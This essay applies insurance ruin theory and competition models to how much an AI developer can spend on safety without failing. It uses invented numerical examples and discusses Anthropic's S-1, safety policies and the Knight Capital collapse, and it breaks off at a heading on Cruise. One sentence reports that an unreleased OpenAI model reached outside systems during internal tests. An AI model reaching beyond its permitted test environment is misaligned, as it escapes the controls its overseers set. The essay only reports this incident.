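# How much safety spending and deployment risk an AI developer can survive

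## What survival means for an AI developer, and a simple model of its limits

AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. They spend money on making models more capable and on making them safer. Staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests, guard it against theft and monitor how customers use it. Sometimes the company delays releasing a finished model for months. Safety spending includes the money, computing power and staff time used for this work, and the income a company gives up by delaying a release. Deployment risk is the chance and size of the losses a company causes by releasing or using a model.

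An AI developer can fail by spending so much on safety, or delaying deployment so long, that its income no longer covers its costs. It can also fail by spending so little that an accident or a lawsuit eventually costs more than it can pay. Safety spending thus has an upper and a lower limit, and the distance between them matters. Insurance mathematicians have worked on a closely related problem for more than a century, and their simplest model shows both limits in one formula. The formula is of little use without a clear idea of what the company is supposed to survive.

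### Which events count as failure

Insolvency is the plainest case of an AI developer failing to survive. A company is insolvent on the balance-sheet test when its debts exceed its assets, and on the cash-flow test when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. The U.S. Code (2023) applies the balance-sheet test to people and companies that owe money to the federal government, with a presumption of insolvency for debtors who generally fail to pay on time. Saavedra and Hopkins, writing for the law firm Weil, count three definitions of "insolvent" in the US Bankruptcy Code, and the one for corporations is also a balance-sheet test. British law uses both tests. The statute, as quoted by the publisher Chase Cambria, requires courts to include "contingent and prospective liabilities" in a company's debts, which would matter to an AI developer with a large lawsuit pending.

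A developer can pass one test and fail the other. It might own data centres and shares worth far more than its debts but lack the cash for this month's chip rental. Or it might have plenty of cash but face claims that, at a fair valuation, exceed the value of everything it owns.

An insolvent company does not always close. *Bankruptcy Resolution* (2024), a study of Chapter 11, the American reorganisation procedure, notes that a firm may restructure and emerge from it. The study also finds signs that some firms prepare for this up to four years ahead, so as to emerge with less debt at their creditors' expense. It still makes sense to count insolvency as failure, because the original owners lose the company's future profits along with its present assets, whether it shuts down or its creditors take it over. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) draws on work by the economists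 Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who treat both outcomes as "firm death".

In a distress sale, the owners accept a buyer only because the company is about to run out of money, though the products may keep running and the staff may keep their jobs. A sale by owners who could have carried on is only a change of ownership. Forced closure can happen without a shortage of money, since a government or court can order even a rich company to close.

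Losing competitive relevance is not in itself failure. A developer whose models fall a year behind can go on for a long time selling cheaper models to customers who do not need the best. Its founders may feel that they have lost, but the company still operates and makes its own decisions. Falling behind does reduce income, which can later lead to insolvency or a distress sale. Organisational survival, then, means that the developer goes on operating under its own control, without insolvency, forced closure or a distress sale.

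### The company's ruin and humanity's

This definition leaves out the survival of humanity, though parts of the literature use the same vocabulary for both. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger models and research into safety. A regulator tries to minimize the probability of catastrophe, which is "an absorbing loss of human control over AI". An absorbing state is one that cannot be left once entered, so a company's liquidation is also an absorbing state.

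Gan measures the danger with a hazard rate, the probability per month that the catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). In Gan's main scenario, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, or an H of about 1.4. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, halves H and lowers the probability to 51%. Gan says these figures follow from assumed risk judgments and are not estimates. In this calculation, the limits on safety research are the service that customers lose and the delay that a rival could exploit, not the developer's cash balance.

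*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses "survival threshold" in a third sense, to mean the value an advanced AI system must reach for deploying it to break even on average, after subtracting the expected cost of a systemic disaster. The threshold applies to a single decision, so a company whose system falls short of it could still be in excellent financial health.

What happens to an AI developer can differ from what happens to everyone else. A copyright judgment could bankrupt a developer without making anyone less safe. A developer could also stay solvent until its model causes a disaster so large that solvency no longer matters. Limited assets widen this difference. A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court might order. Trout explains that such a company takes too little care because it has less to lose than the full damages. A disaster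 that costs $40 billion would bankrupt a developer with $30 billion, and so would one that costs $4 trillion. The developer's financial calculations therefore leave out almost all the harm from the larger disaster, which falls on other people.

### The ruin model

The standard tool for the company's side of the problem is ruin theory, which comes from insurance. An insurer collects premiums steadily and pays occasional large claims, and its managers want to know how likely the claims are to exhaust its money. Filip Lundberg introduced the basic model in 1903, and Harald Cramér made it rigorous in 1930, according to *Ruin theory incorporating MIPP-type jumps* (Hu and Sayit, 2026).

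To apply it to an AI developer, put net income in place of premiums, and put the losses that follow from deploying models in place of claims. Such losses might be damages, fines, refunds or the cost of withdrawing a product. The developer starts with a reserve u, the cash and reliable credit from which it can absorb losses. The reserve grows by c each year, where c is the income left after all ordinary costs. Losses arrive at random, on average λ of them per year, and the date of one tells nobody anything about the date of the next. Each loss has a random size with mean μ. After t years the reserve stands at

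U(t) = u + ct − (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N),

where N is the number of losses so far and the Xs are their sizes. Ruin comes when U(t) first drops below zero. The ruin probability, ψ(u), is the chance that this ever happens.

Ruin is certain, however large the starting reserve, unless annual income c exceeds average annual losses λμ. If the two are equal, the reserve has no tendency to grow or shrink, but random fluctuations will eventually take it below zero. If c is greater than λμ, the reserve tends to grow, and the company has some chance of never being ruined.

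That chance depends on how loss sizes vary. The exponential distribution is the easiest to work with. In it, small losses are common, larger ones are steadily rarer, and about 13.5% of losses are more than twice the mean. The loss ratio, ρ = λμ/c, is the share of income that losses consume on average.

A developer that starts with no reserve at all has a probability of exactly ρ of ever falling below zero. For a developer that does have a reserve, ρ is the probability that the reserve ever falls below its starting level. Once it has done so and set a new low, the situation repeats itself, and the probability of a still lower low is again ρ. Exponential losses have a convenient property: the part of a loss that carries the reserve below its old low again has mean μ, whatever came before. The deepest fall is therefore a sum of exponential steps, where each step leads to another with probability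 ρ. Ruin happens when that sum exceeds u, and the probability of this is

ψ(u) = (λμ/c) · exp(−(1/μ − λ/c)u).

In an invented example, a company has a reserve of $30 billion and an income of $10 billion a year. It suffers a loss every two years on average (λ = 0.5), and the mean loss is $15 billion. Losses therefore average $7.5 billion a year, or 75% of income, so ρ is 0.75. The exponent is −0.5, and ψ is 0.75 × 0.607, or 45.5%. The company has this chance of eventually failing even though it gains $2.5 billion a year on average after losses.

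### Adding safety spending

A developer can also spend money to make losses less frequent. Gauchon, Loisel and colleagues (2020) added this choice to the model in *Optimal prevention strategies in the classical risk model*, with insurers' prevention programmes in mind. Each unit of prevention lowers income by one unit and reduces the rate at which losses arrive, but each further unit reduces that rate by less than the one before.

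In the invented example, suppose that spending s billion a year on safety lowers income to c = 10 − s and the loss rate to λ = 0.5·exp(−0.4s). Each additional billion then prevents about a third of the remaining losses, while the average loss stays at 15 billion. These assumptions give the following results.

| Safety spending per year | Income left | Average years between losses | Average yearly growth of the reserve | Ruin probability |
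|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 45.5% |
| 2 | 8 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 13.2% |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.7% |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 40 | 2.1 | 2.7% |
| 8 | 2 | 49 | 1.7 | 2.8% |
| 9 | 1 | 73 | 0.8 | 4.2% |
| 9.8 | 0.2 | 101 | 0.05 | 44.6% |

The first few billion in annual safety spending account for most of the reduction in ruin probability. The probability then hardly changes over a wide middle range, but rises sharply as spending approaches 10 billion. At 9.8 billion, the developer suffers a loss only about once a century, but it keeps just 0.2 billion a year and would need 75 years to earn back an average loss.

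If the owners will tolerate a ruin probability of 10%, they can spend between about 2.6 and about 9.5 billion a year on safety. Spending less allows too many losses to occur, and spending more leaves too little income to rebuild the reserve. At about 9.85 billion or more, the remaining income no longer covers even the few losses that still occur, so ruin is certain.

The company is safest when it spends 7.5 billion on prevention. Gauchon and colleagues prove that this amount does not depend on the reserve. Their proof rescales time, because running the whole process faster or slower changes when ruin happens but not whether it happens. So only the ratio of expected losses to income after prevention matters, and the safest spending minimizes that ratio. In their formula, the safest amount equals income before prevention plus λ/λ′, where λ is the loss rate and λ′ is its (negative) slope at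 that amount. In the example, this is 10 − 1/0.4 = 7.5.

A developer that wanted the largest expected wealth would spend much less, about 2.75 billion, the point at which the last dollar of safety spending saves exactly one dollar of expected losses. Its reserve would then grow by an average of 4.75 billion a year, compared with 2.13 billion at the safest level of spending, but its probability of ruin would be 9.3% instead of 2.7%. Gauchon and colleagues note that an insurer has to choose between maximising expected wealth and minimising the probability of ruin. In the example, the wealth-maximising amount is barely above the lower limit, so if the developer's managers were a little too optimistic about how well safety work prevents losses, they would be outside the limits without knowing it.

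Shareholders may favour the larger amount. Gauchon and colleagues also consider owners who cap the reserve at a fixed level and pay themselves anything above it as dividends. The expected total of these dividends is largest at the safest level of spending, because ruin ends the dividends. However, this total counts a dollar paid in fifty years the same as a dollar paid today, and few investors would value them equally.

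The safest amount of safety spending does not depend on the developer's reserve, but the range of acceptable spending does. With a smaller reserve, the developer has to spend more on safety to reach the same ruin probability, and the most it can afford to spend is lower. At the same 10% tolerance, the range is about 1 to 9.7 billion with a reserve of 60 billion, and 4.6 to 9.1 billion with a reserve of 15 billion. With a reserve of less than about 7 billion, no level of spending meets the tolerance. The range also narrows if the owners tolerate less risk. With a reserve of 30 billion, it is 4.4 to 9.2 billion at a 5% tolerance, and no level of spending meets a 2% tolerance.

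The limits depend even more on how well the spending works. If each billion removed about 18% of the remaining losses instead of a third, the safest amount to spend would fall to 5 billion, and the probability of ruin would still be above 22%. Safety spending helps the company only as long as it cuts losses by a larger proportion than it cuts income. Some losses may also be impossible to prevent. In Gauchon and colleagues' numerical example, half of all claims arrive whatever the insurer does, and the safest spending under their formula is only about 2 out of an income of 10.

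The paper also examines a case that seems plausible for AI, in which prevention has no effect until spending passes some minimum. Security against theft might work this way, since a thief needs only one weakness to get in. Spending less than the minimum costs money and prevents nothing, so the company should compare spending nothing with the best amount above the minimum, and choose whichever gives the lower loss ratio.

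Economists who study liability describe the two limits similarly. In the work by Evans and Gilpatric that Trout discusses, a firm can fail because of poor profits or the cost of an accident. When accident costs are the main threat, the wish to survive can lead a firm to take more care than a company with unlimited funds would. When poor profits are the main threat, the firm takes less care than either that company or an ordinary judgment-proof firm. This result assumes that profits cluster around a single most likely value. That assumption may not hold for a firm betting on a major product launch, a description that fits AI developers rather well. Trout notes that such a firm may face something closer to great success or disaster, and that its level of care can then rise and fall irregularly with its assets.

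### What the model takes for granted

The ruin probabilities in the table have no time limit, so they don't show how soon ruin is likely to come. At 9.8 billion of safety spending, the ruin probability is 44.6%, but the chance of ruin within the first ten years is only about 1.3%, because losses are so rare. With no safety spending, the first loss comes after two years on average and ruins the company in about 6% of cases. In this model, spending too much on safety ruins a company more slowly than spending too little, partly because income is perfectly steady. Real income fluctuates, and a company that keeps a margin of 0.2 billion on 10 billion could fail in its first bad year without any accident.

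The model also holds safety spending constant. *Optimal Protective Investment in the Classical Risk Model* (Klinge and Schmeck, 2026) lets the insurer adjust it continuously. The best amount is still constant if spending only makes losses rarer, but it depends on the current reserve if spending also makes them smaller. *Optimal prevention of large risks with two types of claims* finds that when prevention reduces only large claims, and these are sufficiently more severe than the small ones, an insurer with a surplus should invest more in prevention than one without. An AI developer whose safety work is aimed mainly at rare disasters would likewise have reason to spend more as it grows richer.

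In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) followed roughly 350 American firms that went bankrupt and held permits to discharge pollutants into public waters. The rate at which these firms exceeded their permitted limits rose by 50% as bankruptcy approached, then returned to its earlier level after they filed. If AI developers behave the same way, λ rises as u runs down, and the formula gives too low a ruin probability for a company already in trouble.

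A developer's reserve may be less secure than the cash assumed in the model. With exponential losses, a cash reserve and 4 billion of safety spending, each further 15 billion of reserve cuts the ruin probability by slightly more than half. Promyslov, Romanov and Yurieva (2026), in *Exact solution of the ruin problem with proportional investments*, analyse an insurer that keeps a constant fraction of its reserve in a risky asset. The insurer's ruin probability falls far more slowly as its reserve grows, and if the asset is volatile enough, ruin is practically certain however large the reserve. A developer that counted shares in its business partners as part of its reserve would have a similar problem.

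Financial planners often use runway instead, which is how long the reserve will last at the current rate of cash use. A company with 30 billion that uses 6 billion a year has a runway of five years. This figure is useful, but it leaves out large losses, which arrive all at once rather than draining the reserve smoothly. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (Ichiba and Shi, 2026) cites earlier work showing that smooth approximations to the insurance model can seriously understate the probability of ruin, because a single sudden loss can take the reserve below zero.

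Safety spending may also increase revenue. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the company that provides a model gains from making it safer because it can charge other firms more for access. In the ruin model, a billion of safety spending would then lower c by less than a billion, so the upper limit would rise. The paper's analysis covers errors with modest consequences, not catastrophes. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes in their accounts, but it is more doubtful that they will pay for one that is less likely to harm strangers.

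Most disagreement about how much a developer can afford to spend on safety concerns four further assumptions. The first is that losses are independent. Hu and Sayit model claims that arrive in clusters instead of singly, and find that this changes the income an insurer needs to avoid certain ruin. An AI developer's losses may also cluster, because one fault could cause many at once.

The model also assumes that the developer can pay for every loss and then continue with the same customers and income. A loss that led to forced closure or a lasting collapse of trust would not fit this assumption, even if its direct cost were small.

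The model also leaves out new capital, so a developer whose costs exceed its income is certain to be ruined. In practice, such a company can survive for years if investors keep funding it. Some actuarial versions of the model allow for this, including the one in *A dynamic optimal reinsurance strategy with capital injections in the Cramer-Lundberg model* (2024). For an AI developer, much would depend on whether investors were still willing to provide money just after a large loss, when the company needed it most.

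Finally, the model leaves out rivals. Income depends only on the developer's own safety spending, so a company that delays a model by six months loses only six months of revenue. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, two firms each choose how fast to develop, and each firm's best speed depends on the other's progress. If customers move to whichever developer releases first, the same delay could cost far more than 10 − s allows for, and the upper limit on safety spending could be much lower than 9.5 billion.

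## The view that competition caps what a developer can spend on safety

In the ruin model, a developer that spends a billion dollars on safety loses a billion dollars of income and keeps all its customers. People who see competition as the main limit think this greatly understates the loss. Money, staff and computing power used for safety are not used to make models more capable, and testing delays their release. Customers may then leave for a rival, followed by investors and researchers. A developer that has lost all three cannot pay for much safety work, and governments and other companies have little reason to listen to it. If this view is right, the most a developer can spend on safety is far less than its income.

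### How a developer loses ground

A business that pays for access to a model can often switch suppliers quickly, with only small changes to its software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this slowed Anthropic's growth in the summer of 2026, when its models fell behind those of OpenAI and others for a few months. Anthropic's revenue still rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

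Mowshowitz also mentions problems over how long Anthropic keeps the data of customers who use its Fable model. Keeping data can help a developer detect misuse, and Anthropic has studied how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. If that is the reason for Fable's terms, they are a small example of a safety measure that reduces sales. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some startups were also uneasy after the two companies pledged in September 2026 to slow the pace of AI development, though those customers have not necessarily left.

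Developers need capital because they pay for computing power long before they know what a model will earn. In June 2026, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called training an extremely capital-intensive business, according to 杨's article *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. By November the company had committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it to computing power and infrastructure, and it would still owe that money if it delayed a model. Investors have less reason to finance commitments on this scale if they doubt that a developer can keep up with competitors.

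Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic also names the loss of key staff as a risk to its business. Researchers who want to work on the strongest models have a reason to leave a company that no longer builds them. If they leave, the company loses their expertise, including on safety.

The last step in the argument is that a developer at the frontier has influence, because it can try out safety methods on the strongest models and set practices that others copy. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, the research organisation GovAI responded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It hoped that other companies would adopt the policy's new risk reports, but feared that they would treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Other developers can copy a leading developer's compromises as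 easily as its safeguards, so if it kept its lead by cutting safety work, its influence might do more harm than good.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. According to the filing, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company therefore has legal room to give up some profit for safety, so any cap on its safety spending would come from the market.

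Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to do the research that produces better AI. In his paraphrase, Anthropic claims its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't do this. He also concludes the company will not slow down on its own. It will let evaluators work inside the company, but wants the rest of its proposals for "Pacing the Frontier" to apply to the whole industry.

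The competitive argument is stronger when AI speeds up AI research, because a developer with a better model then also improves faster. A small lead can grow, and a delay sets a developer further back. In an amended filing of November 2, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic also warned, Ortutay reports, that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The plan it considers necessary for its business could therefore also make serious losses more likely.

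A prospectus is weak evidence of how large the competitive danger is. Companies list every serious risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and Anthropic's list took up 93 pages. Companies also want to sell shares, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down how much it would give up for safety. The prospectus is better evidence of what the company intends to do. If it has told investors it will slow down only with the rest of the industry, they will have grounds to complain if it slows down alone.

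Anthropic had publicly made a similar argument in June. Its policy head, Marina Favaro, and its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good and that the world should have the option. They also warned that whoever continued while others paused might take the lead, and that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos.

Company safety policies also take competitors into account. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework. Many readers had understood the early versions as a promise to pause whenever safeguards fell short, even if no other developer did, and critics of the February rewrite said it replaced an unconditional promise with a conditional one. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. The version in force since July has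 a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company's assessment of a model's risks is adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds relatively little to risks that other developers' systems create anyway, the assessment needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). The argument from competition is therefore harder to use, but it can still be used as a reason to proceed.

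In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed not to deploy models with "High" capability until it had sufficiently minimised the associated risks. But it said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" after rigorous checks. AI News called this one of the most consequential additions to the framework. Both companies have now written down circumstances in which a rival's behaviour can change what they consider safe enough.

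OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). So a leading developer can stop important work for safety reasons without going out of business. But pausing one training run costs much less than holding back a finished product for months, which is the size of delay the view is mainly about.

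### When safety spending also costs sales

The ruin model can include lost sales. This example keeps the earlier one's losses, its reserve of $30 billion, and its income of $10 billion a year before safety spending.

Suppose that each dollar of safety spending now also drives away half a dollar of income. If the developer spends s billion a year, it keeps c = 10 − 1.5s, and its loss ratio is

ρ = 7.5·exp(−0.4s) / (10 − 1.5s).

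This ratio and the ruin probability are both lowest where a little more spending would cut losses and income by the same proportion, so that 0.4 = 1.5/(10 − 1.5s). This gives s ≈ 4.2, an income of 3.75 billion and a loss ratio of about 0.38. The lowest ruin probability is therefore about 10.9%, so no level of safety spending meets a 10% tolerance.

The table shows how much depends on the half-dollar. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

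| Effect of each safety dollar on other income | Safest spending | Lowest ruin probability | Spending that meets a 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 25 cents | 10.8 | 0.8% | 2.3 to 13.2 |
| None | 7.5 | 2.7% | 2.6 to 9.5 |
| Loses 25 cents | 5.5 | 6.1% | 3.0 to 7.0 |
| Loses 50 cents | 4.2 | 10.9% | None |
| Loses a dollar | 2.5 | 22.5% | None |

Lost sales greatly lower the cap. If each dollar spent on safety also loses the developer 50 cents of other income, spending $7.5 billion a year, the safest amount when no sales were lost, leaves it $1.25 billion short every year even without an accident. Ruin is then certain at any spending above about $6.3 billion. A developer that ignored its rivals when planning its safety budget could overspend in this way.

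But the developer should still spend a lot on safety. With no safety spending, the ruin probability is 45.5% in every row, and even in the 50-cent case the best budget cuts it by about three quarters. The developer narrowly misses the 10% tolerance in that case, and would meet it with a reserve of about 32 billion or a loss of 45 cents per safety dollar instead of 50. Competition lowers the maximum acceptable safety budget and slightly raises the minimum, because a developer with less income needs to prevent more losses.

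The half-dollar is an invented figure, and real losses of income are unlikely to be so regular. A developer may lose almost no sales during the first few weeks of testing, but a great many during a further month if a rival releases a better model. Near such a point, a developer could be unable to afford another month of testing even if it had plenty of money.

### The tradeoff between safety and performance

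*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by Trager, Emery-Xu and a co-author, models how competing developers split their spending between safety and performance. A developer's performance relative to the others determines how competitive it is, and safety determines the probability of a disaster, meaning a harmful outcome of the technology rather than a developer's insolvency. The safety tax is the performance a developer gives up by spending on safety. The model also includes a tax in the other direction, because money spent on performance is no longer available for safety.

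Better performance can make safety more expensive. A model that can carry out long projects without supervision needs more checking than one that only answers questions. The parameter θ measures how quickly the cost of safety rises with performance.

Cheaper computing power lets a developer afford more of both safety and performance, but whether this makes the developer safer depends on θ. When developers are identical, cheaper compute makes them safer only if an equal increase in both kinds of spending raises safety relative to performance. If θ is high, developers use the cheaper compute to build more capable models, and the extra safety work does not keep up with the extra danger. Making compute more expensive would then improve safety, which the paper presents as another way to express the idea that slower AI development may be safer.

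The model supports the claim that competition holds back safety spending. Safety tends to be highest when one developer has an overwhelming advantage, because it can spend on safety with little fear of losing its lead. Safety is lower when developers are evenly matched, and it can be lowest when one developer has only a small lead, because those just behind may give up safety to catch up.

This is a problem for a developer that wants to stay ahead so that it can be careful. A very large lead would let it do so, but a small one may provoke its rivals into taking more risk, which the leader's own caution may not offset. The authors find a similar problem with subsidies. Helping the more safety-conscious of two developers can push its rival to take more risk, whereas helping the rival does not push the careful developer as far. They think it is usually better to help the careful developer if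 its rival believes there is almost no danger, but that it is unclear which to help when their beliefs are closer. By the same reasoning, a careful developer's commercial success does not always make the industry safer.

The authors doubt that changing prices alone is a promising policy. They prefer conditional subsidies, such as cheaper compute for developers that pass a safety audit. A developer could then gain some performance by being safe, which would weaken the tradeoff between the two.

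### Too rushed to be careful, or not willing

A developer may spend little on safety because it can't afford more, or because it doesn't want to. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might try to cause harm, separates these cases in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In the first, a "rushed reasonable developer" shares the beliefs and values of someone who worries about AI risk but is under pressure to go ahead, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and the developer thinks it would be disastrous if the competitor caught up. In the second, which Redwood calls "limited political will", the developer puts much less weight on the risks, though staff or outsiders can still influence it.

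Redwood suggests measuring the burden of a safeguard by how much it slows the developer's progress. Suppose a safeguard slows a developer by 20%, and its competitor is a year behind but would otherwise move at the same speed. The competitor then gains a fifth of a year each year and catches up in five years. If the lead were three months, it would catch up in fifteen months. If the developer stopped completely, the competitor would catch up in one year or three months, respectively. A rushed developer with a real lead can therefore use moderate safeguards for quite a long time before losing that lead, but can stop completely only for a short time.

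Cheaper safety methods directly help a rushed developer. It uses whatever reduces risk most per unit of cost, so a better method reduces risk further on the same budget. Redwood adds that such a developer would tend to spend more on safety as it became more capable, because further progress would be worth less to it. This supports the case for staying ahead, but less than it seems to, because competitors obtain the same advances by hiring people, studying products, talking to researchers or hacking.

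A developer that is unwilling to spend more on safety may use competition as an excuse. More money or a longer lead might not increase its safety budget at all, but pressure or evidence that changes its mind could. Employees who are valuable to the company can negotiate, for example by threatening to quit, and can ask for the measures that reduce risk most for a given cost to the company. The need to keep staff, which the competitive argument treats as a reason to move fast, then becomes a reason to spend more on safety.

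Pressure from people who know less about the risks often works badly. A developer that wants to calm its staff, an outside assessor or the public will choose the measures that satisfy them with the least effort, and these may do little for safety. Redwood expects both kinds of situation to occur in the development of dangerous AI. If so, competition will limit what some developers can do while others stop well short of that limit, so no single cap will describe every decision.

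If a developer gains a longer lead and spends no more on safety, competition was probably not what had held its spending back. Sharma proposes that, before a launch, the finance chief should work out what a 90-day delay would do to cash, computing bills and promises to customers. A company that could easily survive the delay but releases a poorly tested model anyway cannot say that waiting would have bankrupted it. It may still fear for its lead, so it should have to explain how the delay would affect that lead.

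### Whether safer models sell better

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes a market in which a developer's customers benefit from safety, whereas the competitive argument assumes that they want performance and get nothing from safety. One company provides an AI model to several firms that compete to sell their own products. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and decide how much to produce. Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, raise a firm's costs, so a safer model is worth more to the firm.

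Each firm has a target level of safety,

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where b is the cost of having too little safety training, A is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of additional safety data, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. The firm pays for whatever part of this target the provider has not already supplied. With β = 0.5, doubling the penalty for accidents raises the target by 59%. More customers, larger fines or cheaper safety data all lead to more investment.

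Competition between these firms generally increases their spending on safety, which is the opposite of what the competitive argument implies. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others, so the firms together invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

An AI developer is usually the provider, which is in a less favourable position. Its safety work benefits every firm that uses the model, but it has to bargain for its share of the gain. If firms pay by subscription and the provider has half the bargaining power, it receives only half of what its investment is worth to them. It may therefore invest too little even by the industry's own standard. In the ruin example, selling safer models could move a developer to a better row of the table, but probably not as far as the benefits to its customers would justify, because it would have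 to bargain for its share of them.

The main analysis assumes that no firm drives another out, but its profit formula implies that, with two firms, the survivor's incentive to invest would drop suddenly when its rival left. A small cut in the survivor's unit costs is worth 4/(4 − γ²) times as much just before the exit as just after, where γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. For nearly identical products, the reward drops by about a quarter, because lower costs no longer take sales from a rival and only help the firm sell more to its own market. A firm may therefore invest just enough to drive out its rival and then stop. A firm that falls behind also has less and less reason to be careful, because its reward for safety shrinks towards zero as its sales disappear.

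Two assumptions may make the paper's results more favorable to safety investment than the actual market for AI models is. The main model has only one provider, so no other developer can win customers by releasing sooner. It also assumes that more safety investment never makes the AI model less useful, which rules out a safety tax. Even for the everyday errors the paper covers, a very strict minimum standard could make providing an AI model unprofitable and cause the provider to leave the market.

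### Whether only dangerous tasks need expensive safeguards

A developer may not need to apply its most expensive safeguards to everything, because most requests could not lead to a catastrophe however badly the model handled them. Suppose a very careful system, with several models checking each step, costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one. If the developer uses it for one task in a thousand, its total cost of running models rises by 9.9%. Using it for every task would raise the total by 9,900%, and no developer could compete at that cost.

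The extra cost is the share of tasks that get the treatment multiplied by the extra cost per task. If one task in a hundred gets a treatment that makes it cost 100 times as much, the total rises by 99%.

A developer that reserves an expensive treatment for dangerous tasks also has to identify those tasks accurately. Suppose one task in a thousand is dangerous, and a screening system finds all of these but also flags 1% of harmless tasks. The developer then gives the treatment to about 1.1% of tasks, nearly all of them harmless. This raises its total costs by 109% if the treatment costs 100 times as much as handling a task normally, but by only about 10% if it costs ten times as much. Developers can also arrange work so that fewer tasks are dangerous, much as a company gives only a few employees access to its bank account and has everyone else send them requests.

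This weakens the competitive argument when safety costs come from running a model, but weakens it less when they come from work done before release. A developer that delays a model for three months of testing delays it for all its customers, including those who only want help with spreadsheets. It could release a restricted version first, but would still lose the sales that depended on the missing abilities.

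Automated AI research is a harder case. Developing and deploying new models is among the work that needs the most care, because a fault could carry over into every later system. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also thinks it must automate this work to keep up with its rivals. As a developer hands more of its research to AI, dangerous tasks take up a larger share of its computing power, and the safeguards slow down the work it relies on to compete.

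## The view that deployment losses are the nearer threat to survival

People who think deployment losses are the nearer threat argue that a developer should worry first about what its own products might do, and that safety spending mostly helps it stay in business. A developer that falls behind its rivals usually has months or years to cut prices, raise money or build a better model. A company that causes a serious accident can lose its licence within weeks, and a software fault can cost a company more than all its cash in under an hour.

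The ruin model gives this view some support, because a company in the model that spends too little on safety tends to fail sooner than one that spends too much. The model also includes only the direct cost of a loss, but after a bad accident regulators may withdraw a company's permission to operate, customers may leave and lenders may ask for their money back.

### A trading firm that lost its cash in 45 minutes

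Knight Capital, which handled share orders for American brokers, was profitable until August 1, 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, described what went wrong in a 2013 order. A technician had copied new software to seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders, but missed the eighth. That server still held a function Knight had not used for years, and the new software reused the switch that once turned it on. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending out orders without counting those already filled. Knight's staff then removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse. Within 45 minutes, Knight had made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

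Knight had about $365 million in cash, and the loss was about 126% of that. Its assets still exceeded its debts by roughly a billion dollars, but it could not keep trading without cash, and some large brokers had begun sending their orders elsewhere. Within days, a group of investors put in $400 million for about 70% of the company. Getco, a rival, acquired Knight the next year.

Knight was already having a poor year. It had lost about $35 million in Facebook's troubled stock market debut in May and barely made a profit that quarter. But nothing suggests that it would have needed a rescue in August without the faulty software.

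Knight could have prevented the loss with a check that would have taken an hour or so. The regulator found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. This is the best of the cases for the view, because a healthy company lost its independence over such a small omission. Knight was unusually exposed, though, because a trading firm commits its own money with every order. A fault in an AI model usually causes losses for customers first, and the developer pays only if a contract or a court requires it to.

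### How Cruise lost its permits and then its funding

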